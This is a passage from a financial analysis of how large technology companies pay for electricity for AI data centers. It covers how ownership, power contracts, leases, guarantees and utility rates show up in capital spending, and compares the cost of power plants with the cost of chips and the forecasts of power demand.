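| Partner's on-site plant | The partner | As the plant supplies power | Operating expense or lease |
| Network upgrade | The customer or the utility | Upfront or through rates | Capex if the company adds an upfront payment to the data center's cost, otherwise operating expense |

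### Owning the plant

When a company builds its own plant, its payments to contractors and turbine makers are capex, while fuel and maintenance are operating expenses.

Google's parent, Alphabet, moved toward ownership by buying Intersect, a renewable energy developer. Alphabet (2026) put the price at $5.9 billion in its second-quarter report. It completed the purchase on 10 March, six days after the pledge. The pledge can't have prompted the deal, though, because Alphabet had announced the purchase the previous December, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026).

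Alphabet paid $5.9 billion, received $5.1 billion of property and equipment, and took on about $1.4 billion of debt and other net liabilities. It also recorded $2.2 billion of goodwill, the part of the purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets minus liabilities.

Even this purchase seems to have added nothing to reported capex. Alphabet's capex, which was $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026, includes only purchases of property and equipment, and Alphabet lists payments for acquisitions separately. Munster's measure therefore leaves out the $5.1 billion of physical assets that Alphabet gained. Intersect's future construction should count toward capex, because Alphabet includes Intersect's spending in its own accounts.

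Investors would struggle to identify spending on power plants because Alphabet's accounts have no separate line for it. About 60% of the company's "technical infrastructure" is servers and network equipment, and the rest is data center land, buildings and related assets. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter, and data centers made up about 35% of the technical infrastructure portion. If that 35% includes power plants, then Alphabet spent at most about $18 billion on power plants, new buildings and cooling systems combined.

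### Buying electricity from someone else's plant

Under a power purchase agreement, the power plant's owner finances and builds the plant, and the technology company pays as it receives electricity. Alphabet includes energy costs in its cost of revenues, not in its capital expenditures.

For example, in September 2024, about a year and a half before the pledge, Constellation Energy announced a 20-year agreement to sell Microsoft the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 835 megawatts. Constellation said it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the reactor. It would be very unlikely to spend that money without a customer, so Microsoft's promise to buy the power raised Constellation's capex but not Microsoft's.

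Some agreements, called virtual power purchase agreements, deliver no electricity to the buyer, which still buys its power elsewhere. The plant sells its power to the grid at the market price, and the buyer receives certificates showing that the power was renewable. The two sides then settle the difference between the market price and a price they agreed in advance. Suppose a company agrees to $50 per megawatt-hour for a wind farm that produces one million megawatt-hours a year. If the market price averages $40, the company pays the wind farm $10 million. If it averages $60, the wind farm pays the company $10 million.

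LevelTen Energy's *Corporate Accounting Considerations for Virtual Power Purchase Agreements* lists three questions for the buyer's accountants: whether the contract is a lease, whether it is a derivative, and whether the buyer has to include the project company in its own accounts. Ordinary power purchase agreements usually aren't accounted for as derivatives because the seller delivers the power, according to JD Supra. Some virtual ones are, and the buyer then has to keep estimating what the contract is worth, according to Deloitte's *A brief guide to valuation for virtual power purchase agreements (VPPAs)*. If expected power prices fall, the company may report a loss years before it pays the money, which lowers its profit but doesn't affect capex.

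A virtual agreement might also meet the pledge's wording but do little for the households the pledge was supposed to protect. A company with a data center in Ohio could support a new wind farm in Texas, which would add to the country's power supply but not to Ohio's.

Google also pays for supply that requires no new power plant. On a November call about its energy strategy, Alphabet (2026) told investors that it had expanded an agreement with Voltus to create 1 gigawatt of "virtual power plants" in the PJM region. These combine many small resources, such as home batteries and businesses that agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Google would probably record these payments as an operating expense, since it acquires no plant.

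### Contracts that count as leases

A contract to buy power is a lease if it gives the customer the right to control a particular plant for a period of time, according to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies. Under the old US standard, a contract for nearly all of a plant's output could be a lease if the price worked like rent. The current standard, ASC 842, dropped the price test. A customer that takes all the output must now also control how the plant operates for the contract to be a lease, according to Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset*.

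The standard illustrates this with contracts for all of a power plant's output. The customer has a lease if it decides when the plant runs and how much it produces. It has no lease if the contract fixes the operating schedule in advance and the supplier runs a plant that the customer didn't design. A contract for a gas plant's output can easily be either kind, because the owner can turn the plant up or down on request.

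When a lease begins, the company records an asset and a matching debt, based on the fixed payments it has promised. It hasn't paid for the plant in cash, so the lease doesn't raise capex measured as cash purchases. But Microsoft includes finance leases, the kind that most resemble buying an asset with borrowed money, in the capex figure it gives investors. Fitzgerald also counts them in Amazon's total. Leasing the same plant on the same terms could therefore raise Microsoft's reported capex but not Alphabet's.

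Meta leases data centers on a large scale. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its share is about $8 billion, and its lease payments begin in 2028 for the Texas site and 2029 for the Louisiana site. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta would report its share as capex. Meta would have spent the other $33 billion during construction had it built the sites alone. A hyperscaler could use the same arrangement for a power plant, and it would then record much of the cost after 2027.

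### Partners that build at the data center

A contract for power from a partner's plant at the data center is more likely to count as a lease than one for power from a distant wind farm. The on-site plant may serve only one customer, who may well decide when it runs. McDermott expected the pledge to speed up a trend toward such projects, including joint ventures between power producers and data center developers. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy, called on-site power a "practical and efficient bridge" where local rules allow it, but said the grid offered lower costs and a wider range of supply in the long run.

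A partner needs to order equipment for such a plant years ahead, so it can struggle to raise money for the plant before it has a signed customer. Alphabet helps by guaranteeing some of its partners' orders of equipment for its future power purchase and energy agreements. It doesn't disclose how much of this equipment is for on-site plants.

The guarantees covered up to $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to a note in Alphabet's accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies*, and $7.6 billion in June 2026. By the end of September they had tripled to $22.8 billion, as Sean reported in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (2026). None of this is capex, and Alphabet will pay nothing under the guarantees if all goes well. If it does have to pay, it may receive assets in return, and could then own equipment it had expected a partner to own.

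Alphabet leaves an energy company's spending out of its accounts if it doesn't direct the company's most important activities. Guaranteeing a partner's debts doesn't by itself bring the partner's spending into those accounts. A hyperscaler that wanted to keep a power plant out of its capex could therefore support the plant financially and let someone else make the main decisions.

### Utility rates and network upgrades

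In many states, a data center has to buy its electricity from a regulated utility, which recovers the cost of new supply through the data center's rate. The technology company records the electricity bills as an operating expense.

In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 gigawatts of energy storage to help the utility DTE Electric supply an Oracle data center in the state, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). DTE holds the contracts, so Oracle's share of the cost should appear in its electricity bills rather than its capex.

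Google has several agreements of this type. One helps Georgia Power get another 96 megawatts from its Vogtle and Hatch nuclear plants. Another, with Xcel Energy in Minnesota, includes what Alphabet calls the largest long-duration battery project announced anywhere. Entergy Arkansas estimates that its agreement with Google will save its 738,000 customers more than $2.1 billion, or about $2,850 each. The estimate comes from a utility that wants Google's business, but if it is roughly right, Google is paying considerably more than the cost of serving its data centers. Such a payment fulfills the pledge's purpose and still appears in Google's accounts as an ordinary running cost.

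Payments for network upgrades are harder to classify because the utility normally owns a new substation or power line even if the data center pays for it. But under US accounting rules, the cost of an asset includes whatever a company has to spend to make it ready for use. A data center can't operate without a power connection, so a company that paid $50 million upfront for a substation could reasonably add the payment to the cost of the building, as capex. If the utility instead paid for the substation and recovered the $50 million through its rates over 15 years, the company would record an operating expense.

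The pledge to pay for upgrades could therefore raise capex even at a company that builds no power plants. Google told investors that it pays the direct cost of connecting its data centers to the grid, but it didn't give an amount or explain the accounting. When a hyperscaler rents a data center, the developer may pay for the grid work first. Charley Daitch, chief executive of Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that his company was willing to pay upfront for such work or provide a financial guarantee. Rowan builds for hyperscalers, which would presumably repay these costs through their rent.

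### An example with one gigawatt of gas power

How a company pays for power can change its reported capex, even when the power plant is the same. Suppose a technology company needs a new 1-gigawatt gas plant for a data center. The figures below are assumed for illustration and ignore taxes and inflation.

- The plant costs $2.5 billion, spread evenly over two years of construction, and lasts 20 years.
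- It produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 91% of its maximum.
- Fuel, staff and maintenance cost $240 million a year, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- An outside owner wants an 8% annual return, which requires $255 million a year for 20 years on top of the running costs.
- Under the lease, the technology company directs the plant and pays the running costs itself. Under the purchase contract, it pays $495 million a year for all the output, whether or not it uses it.

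| | Owned | Leased | Bought under a 20-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in the first year of construction | $1.25 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Average annual cost once the plant runs | $365 million | $495 million | $495 million |
| Commitment at the end of the first year | $1.25 billion still due to builders | $5.1 billion of lease payments | $9.9 billion of electricity purchases |

The purchase contract has the largest disclosed commitment, $9.9 billion, but no capex. That figure includes 20 years of fuel, which the commitments for the owned and leased plants leave out, so the larger figure doesn't mean the company is paying for more power.

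The owned plant looks $130 million a year cheaper because its annual cost includes only running costs and $125 million of depreciation. The outside owner also charges for the use of its money, but the owned plant's annual cost leaves out the return the company could have earned on the $2.5 billion elsewhere, or the interest if it borrowed the money.

The lease could still raise capex later. When the plant opens at the start of the third year, the company records an asset and a matching debt of about $2.5 billion, the present value of its lease payments at 8%. The lease is a finance lease because it covers the plant's whole life. If construction begins in January 2027, a company that includes finance leases in capex would report no capex for the plant in 2027 or 2028 and about $2.5 billion in 2029.

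Only the owned plant therefore supports Munster's forecast for 2027, and it adds $1.25 billion that year. The four hyperscalers would have to start building about 66 such plants in January 2027, and own them all, to account for half of the $166 billion gap between his forecast and the consensus.

The companies also have a financial reason to let others build. Owning the plant would reduce free cash flow by $1.25 billion in each of the two construction years, while the purchase contract would cost nothing until the electricity arrived. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months had fallen 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion.

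However, a company that urgently needs power may care more about speed than cash. Corio told investors that buying Intersect helped Google act with "speed, certainty, and care". If a partner delivers a plant late and data centers stand idle, the company could lose far more than it saved by not building the plant itself.

### Alphabet's trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet said on its third-quarter earnings call that, at the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". Together they total nearly $1.08 trillion, more than five times the roughly $200 billion Alphabet planned to spend on capex in 2026.

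The quarterly report lists $130.5 billion for leases that haven't started, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). The other $21.5 billion of the $152 billion is presumably the "other obligations". Most of that could be Alphabet's conditional promise, disclosed in June, to invest $20 billion in a private company.

Energy is only part of the $924 billion, and Alphabet doesn't say how much. In June, when the total was $811 billion, $707 billion of it came from contracts with more than a year to run. The "significant majority" of that was for long-term supplies of components and production capacity for its computing equipment. The rest was for energy and content licenses, such as the rights to show videos on YouTube. The content licenses came to $7.7 billion at the end of 2025.

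If "significant majority" means at least 80%, Alphabet's commitments for energy and content licenses together came to no more than about $141 billion in June. Some of the energy contracts run until 2054. If nearly all of the $141 billion were for energy and Alphabet spread the payments evenly until then, it would pay about $5 billion a year, as an operating expense. The commitments for chips and servers are much larger, and Alphabet expects to fulfill most of them by 2030. Many will become capex when the equipment arrives, although Alphabet will sell some of the equipment to customers.

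Alphabet's total also excludes energy contracts that have no fixed or minimum purchase. If Google agrees to buy whatever a wind farm produces, with no minimum, the contract could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars over 20 years and never appear among its commitments.

Alphabet's leases may be a better sign that power is becoming more important. Leases that hadn't yet started rose from $85.2 billion in June to $130.5 billion in September. In June, Alphabet described them as primarily related to data centers. By September they were mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, according to Sean. The new wording suggests that Alphabet signed substantial energy leases over the summer, but the company gave no separate figure for them. The leases begin between 2026 and 2031, so many won't add to 2027 capex, even if an analyst counts leases as capex.

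The $22.8 billion of guarantees is the clearest separate figure for power. It is part of a $98.5 billion total of guarantees and similar promises, most of which cover the rent on other companies' data centers. An investor who counted the whole total as support for power supply would overstate that support more than fourfold.

A new US accounting rule will require companies to break down some of their expenses. For Alphabet, the requirement starts with its annual report for 2027. The rule's categories include employee pay, depreciation and purchases of inventory, but not electricity.

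## What power costs beside chips

A power plant costs far less than the data center it supplies. A 1-gigawatt data center filled with Nvidia's newest chips costs about $39.5 billion, while a gas plant of the same capacity costs roughly $2.5 billion. Building and owning the plant would therefore add about 6% to the project's cost.

### What a gigawatt of data center costs

The $39.5 billion estimate comes from a 5 October note by the brokerage Bernstein, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026). It is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet called a rack. Each rack costs about $7.52 million and draws about 220 kilowatts. Bernstein assumes the racks use 78% of the data center's electricity, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. One gigawatt can then power 3,557 racks, which together cost $26.8 billion.

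Bernstein's estimate has no separate line for a power plant, so the table adds one at $2,500 per kilowatt.

| Part of a 1-gigawatt project | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and the rest of the racks | $22.6 billion | 54% |
| Networking in the racks | $4.2 billion | 10% |
| Land and building | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 4% |
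| Other mechanical and electrical systems | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Gas power plant | $2.5 billion | 6% |
| Total | $42.0 billion | 100% |

The AI chips alone cost about $55,000 each, or $14 billion in all, more than five times as much as the gas plant.

Cheaper chips would not change the comparison much. A system built on Google's own chips costs only $2.69 million, but it uses so much less power that one gigawatt supports 9,783 of them, and the total comes to $39 billion. Bernstein's estimates for five systems from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI range from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt.

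Investors often use "power" to mean both the electrical equipment inside a data center and the plant that generates the electricity. Some of the equipment appears in an older Bernstein breakdown of a $35 billion total, reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Transformers, which change the voltage, made up about 5%, and the battery systems that keep computers running through a power cut made up about 4%. "Generators and turbines" made up another 6%, or $2.1 billion. Most of these are presumably backup generators that run only when the main supply fails, because Bernstein counted them among the data center's own mechanical and electrical systems, although the amount is close to the price of a gas plant.

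A data center needs transformers and backup power whether its electricity comes from the company's own plant or the grid. The pledge therefore gave companies no new reason to buy this equipment, unless it led them to open more data centers.

The grid connection is a separate cost. Epoch AI, a research group, lists substations separately from the building in its model of a 1-gigawatt data center. The cost varies by site, but even $500 million of substations and power lines would add only a little over 1% to Bernstein's $39.5 billion. Epoch AI's model assumes all the electricity comes from the grid, and the group says generating power on site would probably make the facility more expensive.

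The price of the racks is uncertain by more than the whole cost of the power plant. In June, Bernstein's *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a Vera Rubin data center at $47 billion per gigawatt. By October, Bernstein had cut its estimate for the racks from $32.3 billion to $26.8 billion, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory prices and how much storage to count. The $5.5 billion difference would pay for two gas plants. A swing in memory prices could therefore hide all of a company's spending on generation.

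Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running a data center. Bernstein estimates the bill for one gigawatt at $1.3 billion a year, assuming a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation would be $6.6 billion a year if the company spread the $39.5 billion evenly over six years.

Epoch AI estimates a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, using a model based on an older Nvidia system and an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Those assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would rise to about $13 billion. That increase is more than seven times the electricity bill, so a data center's owner has more reason to worry about how long its chips stay useful than about what it pays for power.

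### What new power plants cost

A price of $2,500 per kilowatt is fairly high for a gas plant. The advisory firm Stout estimates that a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, costs about $1,200 per kilowatt in favorable conditions. The cost can reach $2,500 or more where turbines are scarce or the site is difficult. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses $2,293 per kilowatt for a plant that opens in 2028.

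The price of a gas plant depends heavily on when it will open. Reported costs were $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for projects due in the next few years and routinely $2,000 or more for those due in 2030 or 2031, according to Latitude Media. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie expects turbines alone to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2019. It says turbines make up 20% to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle project, which implies a total of $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. A company that decided to build because of the pledge would face the higher prices for later projects.

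Other kinds of supply vary much more widely in cost.

| Type of supply | Construction cost per kilowatt | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $1,200 to $2,500 or more | Three to six years' wait for a large turbine |
| Gas-fired boilers with steam turbines | About $2,000 | Depends on the project |
| Fuel cells | More than conventional gas plants | Companies can install them in stages |
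| Solar with batteries, sized for steady supply | About $7,850 per kilowatt of demand | Faster to build than a nuclear plant |
| Restarted nuclear reactor | About $1,900 | Possible only at a few closed plants |
| New large nuclear reactor | More than $13,000 | A decade or more |

The figure for boilers comes from Power Magazine's report of a $2.4 billion contract for 1.2 gigawatts to supply the AI campuses of Applied Digital, a data center developer. Some gas projects cost considerably more. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a proposed 9.2-gigawatt project in southern Ohio that would cost $33 billion, or about $3,600 per kilowatt.

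Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Stout says they still cost more to build than conventional gas plants but gives no price. Oracle's Project Jupiter could use up to 2.45 gigawatts of them, so at least one large buyer seems willing to pay extra for equipment it can add in blocks.

The two nuclear figures are far apart because a restart reuses an existing plant. Constellation's plan to restart 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island for $1.6 billion comes to about $1,900 per kilowatt. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which Georgia Power finished in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 gigawatts. Smaller reactors may eventually be cheaper, but no commercial one supplies the US grid yet. Kairos Power, which is developing small reactors, plans to supply Google with up to 50 megawatts by about 2030 and up to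 500 megawatts by 2035.

Stout estimates the wait for a large gas turbine at three to four years, Utility Dive at about five and Wood Mackenzie at six. A company that ordered one on the day of the pledge would receive it between 2029 and 2032. It would pay deposits earlier, but much of the construction spending would fall after 2027. Small turbines take 18 to 36 months, so one ordered that day could arrive as early as September 2027.

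### Why steady supply costs more than the headline price

AI data centers need "firm" power, which is available at every hour. A price per kilowatt is usually based on a plant's maximum output, which no plant produces all the time.

S&P Global modeled the power supply for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas. A single gas plant would be out of service without warning about 2% of the time and closed for maintenance another 7%, for a total of 788 hours, or nearly 33 days, a year. The data center would need a grid connection or spare equipment to keep running during those hours. To meet one gigawatt of demand even with one unit out of service, a company could buy three 500-megawatt units instead of two. At $2,500 per kilowatt, this would raise the cost of its power supply from $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion.

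Solar panels cost less per kilowatt than a gas plant, at $1,118, but a data center needs far more capacity from them. In S&P Global's example, the panels produce only 28.4% of their maximum output over a year, and the batteries lose a fifth of the energy that passes through them. Meeting the data center's 627 megawatts of demand would take 2,705 megawatts of panels, more than four times that demand, and 903 megawatts of 10-hour batteries. The panels would cost about $3 billion and the batteries $1.9 billion before any tax credits, or about $7,850 per kilowatt of demand in total, more than three times the price of the gas plant. The system would still fall short during several cloudy days in a row.

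Construction prices also usually leave out interest paid while the plant is being built. Stout adds that a data center requires transmission lines, reserves and standby plants, because it uses as much power in the grid's most expensive hours as at any other time.

For a company that buys electricity instead of building plants, the relevant figure is the difference in cost between new and existing supply. Stout estimates that power from new, dedicated plants costs about $69 per megawatt-hour and power from the existing fleet about $32, largely because customers have already paid off many of the older plants. Running a 1-gigawatt data center around the clock would cost about $324 million more a year with new supply. This difference may be the best simple measure of what the pledge could cost a company that had expected to rely on existing plants. The extra expense is an operating expense equal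 to about 5% of the data center's annual depreciation.

### Whether power plants could fill the $166 billion gap

At $2,500 per kilowatt, the gap between Munster's forecast and the consensus equals the cost of 66 gigawatts of power plants. For power plants alone to explain the gap, the four hyperscalers would have to own all of them and pay the whole cost in 2027, on top of any plants analysts had already included in their forecasts.

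Bernstein expects companies to add about 26 gigawatts of data centers in the United States in 2027, according to 东方财富网. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast a worldwide increase of about 50 gigawatts. They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called their earlier figure of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25. To support their forecast, they counted more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027 at just 40 large sites, most of them more than half built. But even 50 gigawatts, which covers all companies worldwide, would need less power than 66 gigawatts of power plants could produce at full output.

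The power industry couldn't easily build that much either. In August 2026, more than 90 gigawatts of generation and storage was under construction in the United States, mostly solar, wind and batteries, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). S&P Global expected about 80 gigawatts of new gas plants through 2030, and Wood Mackenzie expected 63 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030. If the 66 gigawatts were gas plants, the four companies would have to pay in one year for roughly as much gas capacity as the whole country was expected to add in five. Gas turbine orders from all buyers reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, and the highest annual total in recent decades was 66 gigawatts, in 2000.

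The answer depends on what the plants cost and how many the companies own. The table shows how much new supply the four companies would have to arrange, and pay for in 2027, to fill the whole gap.

| Cost per kilowatt | Companies own all of it | Companies own half | Companies own a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 (cheap gas plant) | 138 GW | 277 GW | 553 GW |
| $2,500 (expensive gas plant) | 66 GW | 133 GW | 266 GW |
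| $3,600 (southern Ohio proposal) | 46 GW | 92 GW | 184 GW |
| $7,850 (solar with batteries) | 21 GW | 42 GW | 85 GW |

Only one of these amounts, 21 gigawatts, is below the 26 gigawatts of US data centers that Bernstein expects in 2027. Even that amount would require the companies to supply most of the country's new data centers entirely with their own solar panels and batteries. They would need 4.3 gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt of steady supply, or about 91 gigawatts of panels in total. According to Stout, the EIA expected about 70 gigawatts of new solar nationwide over 2026 and 2027.

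A more realistic calculation starts with the data centers that companies are likely to open. If the companies matched all of Bernstein's 26 gigawatts with new gas plants at $2,500 per kilowatt and owned a quarter of them, they would spend about $16 billion, or 10% of the gap. That would rise to $47 billion, or 28%, at $3,600 per kilowatt and half ownership, and fall to $3 billion, or 2%, at $1,200 per kilowatt and one-tenth ownership. These sums include plants the companies would have built anyway.

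AI companies may well own only a small share of the plants that power their data centers. Utility Dive reported that on 27 March, three weeks after the signing, the utility Entergy Louisiana announced a deal to supply Meta's Hyperion data center from seven new gas plants with a combined capacity of 5.2 gigawatts. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the plants would cost $13 billion to build. If Entergy owns them, as utilities usually do, the cost won't appear in Meta's capital spending.

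Extra data centers would account for the $166 billion gap much more easily than extra power plants. A data center and its gas plant together cost $42 billion per gigawatt, so $166 billion would pay for about 4 gigawatts. If a lack of power would otherwise have delayed 4 gigawatts of data centers beyond 2027, supplying that power in time could account for the whole gap, and 94% of the money would go to the data centers. This is the most plausible way for power to have a large effect on capex. But the pledge can't have had this effect through large turbines ordered after the signing, because they would arrive too late.

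### Whether money is shifting from chips to energy

The available estimates mostly suggest that energy is not getting a larger share of the money, although an investor could take Munster's remark about silicon and power to mean that it is. Creative Strategies found that spending had shifted from facilities toward equipment. It divided about $716 billion of capex into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure, which puts equipment at 70% of the total. In June, Rasgon and colleagues at Bernstein estimated the racks' share of a data center's cost for three generations of Nvidia systems at 67%, then 63%, then 68%.

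The third-quarter split that Fitzgerald reported for Alphabet looks similar, with about 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centers. Bernstein's cost figures show why Alphabet's spending on generation can't be worked out from this split. For a data center with Google's own chips and no power plant, everything outside the racks comes to $12.7 billion of $39 billion, or 33%. If Google also built a $2.5 billion gas plant for it, the share would rise to 37%. Alphabet's 35% is between the two, so it could mean that the company owned plants for about half of its new data centers, or that it owned none and put up more buildings than usual that quarter. Companies build data centers before they fill them with servers, so the split can easily move by a few points for reasons unrelated to power.

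Spending on energy could also grow in dollars while spending on chips grows faster. If a company's energy spending doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while its chip spending rises from $300 billion to $700 billion, energy falls from 3.2% of the total to 2.8%, even though makers of power equipment sell twice as much. The rise in turbine orders is consistent with this pattern, and so is the rise in spending on power equipment inside the racks. Rasgon and colleagues estimate that this equipment costs $150,000 per rack in Vera Rubin, up from $44,000 in Nvidia's previous system. Its cost grew faster than that of the rest of the rack, but it still made up only 1.6% of the rack's cost, and it generates no electricity.

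There is stronger evidence that power determines where companies put their chips. Corio, Google's head of energy, told investors in November that the company follows an "energy first" framework, in which power development helps determine how and where it builds, according to Alphabet. Shortages of grid capacity and equipment had since led the company to put more weight on speed, scale and certainty of delivery. Microsoft and Chevron have announced a 2.67-gigawatt gas complex in West Texas, next to the data center it would supply. The first power is due in about 2028.

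Some chips may go abroad for the same reason. Bernstein estimates that AI equipment shipped worldwide in 2027 will need 43.3 gigawatts of data centers, while it expects the United States to add 26 gigawatts. Part of the gap comes from the delay between shipping equipment and switching it on. But Bernstein also thinks companies may be building more abroad because American projects face political opposition and limits on power. A hyperscaler that moves a data center from Ohio to Malaysia still buys the same chips, so its total capex may hardly change.

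Companies short of power can also use their existing supply to run better chips. Rasgon and colleagues suggest that operators who can't build new space might have to unplug older chips to make room for better ones. Capital spending on chips would then continue without additional power.

Power may also become less of a constraint than Munster expected. In June, Rasgon and colleagues reported that their industry contacts were less worried about power than a year earlier, because workarounds for the shortage seemed to be working. By October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If they are right, a hyperscaler that secured another gigawatt of power in 2027 might have to wait for chips before it could use that power.

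## Forecasts of power demand from UBS and others, and the expected shortage

By most forecasts, American data centers will need far more power by 2028 than the grid can supply, so Munster had good reason to think that companies would compete for power. A shortage can raise capital spending if a company builds its own gas plant to make up for what the grid can't supply, but it can also lower spending if the company postpones the data center, which costs about 16 times as much as the plant.

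### UBS's view of power as a constraint

The Swiss bank UBS described power as a central issue for AI investors in a report of 9 October 2026 (李莹, 2026, *瑞银：AI行情下一阶段看基础设施 电力尤为关键*). Catherine Gordon, the energy and resources specialist who wrote the report, argued that investors were paying less attention to which company had the best AI model and more to whether companies could get power, data centers and financing in time. At an industry exhibition in Singapore, people were more concerned about how fast suppliers could expand than about a fall in demand, according to 李佳 in *瑞银给出AI交易下一主线*.

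Gordon wrote seven months after the pledge and was not reacting to it. Her evidence included long-term power purchase agreements that Alphabet and Amazon had recently signed. These show that both companies care about securing power, but companies usually record the cost of such agreements as an operating expense. Her report is therefore stronger support for Munster's claim that competition is moving toward power than for his claim that capex will rise as a result.

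### Two ways to forecast demand

Forecasters can start from the data centers that companies have announced or from the chips that will go into them.

The first method adds up the capacity of announced projects and discounts it, because many will never open. Suppose developers have announced 100 gigawatts of data centers, of which 20 are under construction and 80 are still plans. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second usually open, the forecast is 50 gigawatts. If only 25% of the second group opens, the forecast falls to 38.

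The discount has to be large because developers often request power at several sites before choosing one. *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Texas alone had more than 474 gigawatts of pending requests to connect to its grid in August 2026, about 90% of them from data centers. That is more than twice the data center capacity that the research firm BloombergNEF expects the whole country to have in 2035.

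BloombergNEF uses the project method for its main forecast, applying historic build rates to its list of projects. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that those rates could be "too generous", given shortages of labor and equipment and public opposition to data centers. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). The record of experienced builders is a poor guide to how many of these projects will open.

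The second method counts chips and multiplies them by the power they draw. The anonymous newsletter Waggs (2026) describes Morgan Stanley's version in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, based on a workbook the bank gave its clients in June. The bank's analysts start with expected chip shipments and divide by eight, the number of chips in a typical server. They multiply by the server's maximum power draw, add 10% for storage and then allow for cooling. They assign about 60% of the total to the United States.

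For example, a million of Nvidia's Rubin chips would fill 125,000 servers. At 14,733 watts each, the servers would draw 1.84 gigawatts. Storage would raise this to 2.03 gigawatts, and cooling would raise it to 2.4 gigawatts if it adds another 20%. The American share would be about 1.5 gigawatts.

The estimate depends heavily on the power draw that the forecaster assumes. By Bernstein's October figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a million chips would need 3.9 gigawatts, about 60% more than in this example, presumably because the racks include more networking and other equipment than the simpler servers do. Two analysts who agreed on chip sales could still differ by tens of gigawatts in their forecasts of power demand.

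### Why BloombergNEF's two forecasts differ

BloombergNEF published two forecasts on 21 July 2026, one based on a count of projects and the other on a count of AI chips. The project forecast is for 118 gigawatts of US data centers in 2030 and 194 in 2035. The chip count suggests the country could need 207 gigawatts by 2033, 63 gigawatts more than the project forecast implies for that year. Utility Dive reported that the two forecasts already differ by 42 gigawatts in 2030.

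The chip forecast is higher because it assumes that only chip supply limits construction. BloombergNEF presents it as an upper bound and attributes the 63-gigawatt gap to limits on energy. The true gap is larger because the project forecast covers all data centers, while the chip forecast covers only AI servers. If half of the 144 gigawatts in the project forecast for 2033 went to other uses, the gap would be 135 gigawatts.

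BloombergNEF suggests four ways the gap could close. Companies could replace old chips with new ones sooner or install more chips abroad, and in both cases they would still buy the chips. They could build data centers and power plants faster than ever, which would raise capex in the United States. Or they could buy fewer chips than analysts expect, which would lower capex. A forecast of a power shortage is therefore compatible with either higher or lower spending.

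Neither method has a long record of success with AI data centers. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 from roughly 78 gigawatts in April 2025 to 106 in December 2025 and 194 in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). Utility Dive called the December figure one of the more aggressive estimates to date, while Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called it "pretty conservative" compared with those of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey.

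The latest increase came mainly from another 101 gigawatts of announced projects, many at an early stage. BloombergNEF had also underestimated how fast companies were building, as had the analysts who forecast capex. US data center capacity passed 47 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast.

The national totals also cover many companies outside Munster's forecast. BloombergNEF expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to have 57 gigawatts of their own US data centers in 2035 and other developers to have 138. The four companies will rent some of the other developers' data centers and fill them with their own chips, but another firm will pay for the building and often for the power supply.

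### The main forecasts compared

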